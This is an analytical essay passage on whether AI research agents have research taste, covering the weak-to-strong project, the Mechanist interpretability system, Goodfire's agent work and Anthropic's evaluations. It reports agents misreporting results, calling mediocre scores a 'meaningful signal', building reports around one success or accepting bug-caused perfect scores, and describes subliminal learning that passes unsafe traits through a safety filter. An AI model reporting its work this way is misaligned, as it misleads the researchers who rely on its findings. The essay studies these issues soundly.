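In the weak-to-strong project, people chose the problem and how to score it, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. For instance, one agent was told to use interpretability tools, and another to think about giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine agents started without directions and soon settled on similar ideas. It scored almost three times the human baseline, or somewhat below 0.69, compared with 0.97 for the team with directions.

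Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured the crowding by having Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training and data filtering, and calculating the entropy of the distribution across families. The formula is the same one that measures uncertainty about hypotheses. Nine agents working in nine different families have an entropy of 3.17 bits. If six work on self-training and the other three each work in a different family, the entropy is 1.45 bits. Entropy collapsed quickly in the team without directions and stayed higher in the team with them.

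Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance didn't work either. A few directions, again including self-training, dominated the pool, and many ideas that sounded well founded turned out to be useless. Agents in IdeaTaste and rTaste also tended to have the same ideas as each other, so this lack of variety isn't limited to one project.

By contrast, the AI company Goodfire reports in *You and Your Research Agent*, an account of its interpretability work with agents, that several agents working on the same open question typically take different approaches. This is an impression from daily use, and Goodfire did not measure diversity. It may still be right, since Goodfire's researchers often ask broad questions with many acceptable answers, while the agents in the weak-to-strong project were all trying to raise the same number.

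The better result with assigned directions fits Kitcher's argument for dividing a group between methods. However, there was only one main team of each kind, so chance may explain part of the difference. The experiment also can't show that the researchers chose good directions, because nine random directions might have helped just as much by making the agents work on different things. A third team with random directions would show how much the researchers' taste contributed.

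Both accounts of the project suggest that agents may not need much taste. Wen, Qiu and colleagues ask whether diversity might be enough, and Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for a lack of taste by trying a huge number of ideas. They inferred this from a single project and did not test it directly. The argument works best when checking an idea takes little time or money. In interpretability, someone usually has to read the explanation and decide whether the evidence supports it. If that takes half an hour, judging a thousand explanations would take 500 hours, and an agent that could pick the best twenty in advance would reduce that to 10 hours.

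### Agents that study mechanisms

The most ambitious example in interpretability is the Mechanist system (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026). People set the objective and the criteria for success, and can redirect the system at any stage. Four agents generate hypotheses, run experiments, verify the results and decide what to revise. They can consult a map of 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a library of 32 methods. The paper presents four case studies, in which all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

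The first extends earlier work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. Mechanist trained a teacher model to behave unsafely in chemistry laboratories, kept only the answers that a filter judged safe, and trained a student on them. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, compared with 20.3% for the untrained model and 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher.

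That last comparison was a good control because it rules out the possibility that any training on laboratory answers would have the same effect. The filter could still have missed some subtly unsafe answers. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely because it used a trait easier to filter out. A teacher that preferred bananas produced pictures of fruit, and Mechanist removed every banana. A student trained on the rest drew a banana as its favourite fruit 25.6% of the time, compared with about 2% for both controls.

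The second case study is about how models separate facts from other people's beliefs. A model may have learned that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, and then be told that James believes it is in Los Angeles. Some models then give the wrong city when asked where the final is, or when asked what James believes. In Pythia-1B, a small model, Mechanist switched off the attention heads that seemed most important for each kind of question.

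| Intervention | Accuracy on what the person believes | Accuracy on what is true |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off one "attributed belief" head | fell from 0.86 to 0.34 | remained at 0.71 |
| Switching off the "personal belief" heads | rose to 1.00 | fell from 0.78 to 0.21 |

The two experiments are informative together because general damage to the model would probably have lowered both kinds of accuracy in each. But the second row has a simpler possible explanation. Without those heads, the model may just repeat whatever the text says, which would give the right answer about James and the wrong one about the final. The heads might then keep any false statement from overriding the model's knowledge, whether or not it is somebody's belief. Repeating the test with a false statement that isn't attributed to anyone would distinguish the two explanations.

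In the third case study, Mechanist uses these heads to improve the model's answers. A small classifier identifies the kind of question, and the system strengthens the matching heads. The fourth applies a similar approach to scientific models. Mechanist looks for features that represent biological properties and steers the model towards a desired outcome, instead of generating many candidates and ranking them.

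These are substantial findings, but four case studies don't provide a success rate. People chose the objectives, though the system then chose hypotheses and experiments that could distinguish between explanations. In a comparison by Wang, Fang and colleagues, Mechanist's hypotheses got higher ratings for novelty, impact and testability than those of Claude Code and an earlier AI scientist. Such ratings are weak evidence of taste. Si and colleagues found that ratings can change a great deal once somebody runs the experiments, and *ResearchGym* notes that model judges' ratings correlate poorly with results.

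Goodfire's account comes closer to testing whether an agent can choose its own question, although it describes a company's experience with 2025 models rather than a controlled trial. Its researchers gave their agent, Scribe, a DNA model called Evo 2, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to "find interesting SAE features". One of the several features Scribe picked responds to ribosomal RNA, and human researchers had already chosen that feature for their paper on Evo 2. This suggests some agreement about what is interesting, but it was only one run, and Scribe might have drawn on the paper or the feature might be unusually obvious.

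Goodfire had more trouble with how agents judged results. Its researchers found that agents were bad at deciding when to accept a null result and when to try another approach, and that they tended to interpret results optimistically. An agent might call a mediocre score a "meaningful signal", build its report around the one input in a hundred that worked, or accept a perfect result that was obviously due to a bug. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did nearly the opposite and gave up on positive claims too readily. But they also generalized from too little evidence, concluding that nothing could work.

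Goodfire was more positive about the follow-ups that agents propose after a successful experiment. Its researchers found these proposals surprisingly good and often ran several in parallel. A follow-up starts from a result that somebody has already found interesting, so the agent doesn't have to choose the problem. Goodfire also used separate models as critics to catch shortcuts and errors. People still had to check the results, and this checking had become the main limit on how many experiments they could use.

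### Who chooses the experiments inside laboratories

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which people supply the goals and Claude is increasingly able to find the methods. According to the report, people still have an advantage in research taste, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust, and recognising dead ends. Anthropic also found that its staff now had far more ideas and projects than they could pursue, which makes choosing among them more important.

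Claude does much better when the goal is fixed. In one test, it has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. As in the weak-to-strong project, Claude gets a clear measurement after every change, so the result is weak evidence of whether it would choose a worthwhile problem.

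Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found the same division among its customers. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Most of these sessions were not research, and they show who made the decisions, not who would have made better ones. People may keep a decision because they enjoy making it or are responsible for the outcome.

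METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It relied on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities, because it considered its own measurement of the model too uncertain. Its conclusion fits the evidence from whole projects but is not a separate measurement of taste.

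Anthropic has also compared Claude's choices with those of its researchers. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. Various Claude models saw the session up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

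Since Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, almost any sensible alternative might have done well. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If that figure applies to Mythos Preview, its suggestions would win more than half of all comparisons only if at least 68% of the moments were of the first kind:

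0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50

Anthropic presents the rise from 51% to 64% as an early sign that models are getting better at this kind of judgement, and does not claim that they are better at it than its researchers. With 129 moments, each percentage is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the evidence even for improvement is only moderate. Suggestions from a second researcher at the same moments would make the percentages easier to interpret by showing how often another person's suggestion wins.

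The judge also knew only how the researcher's choice had turned out, because nobody carried out the model's suggestions. In interpretability, a laboratory could often carry out both. If a researcher and an agent disagree about which texts to test a feature on next, running both sets takes a few seconds of compute. People who don't know who proposed which set could then say which result taught them more.
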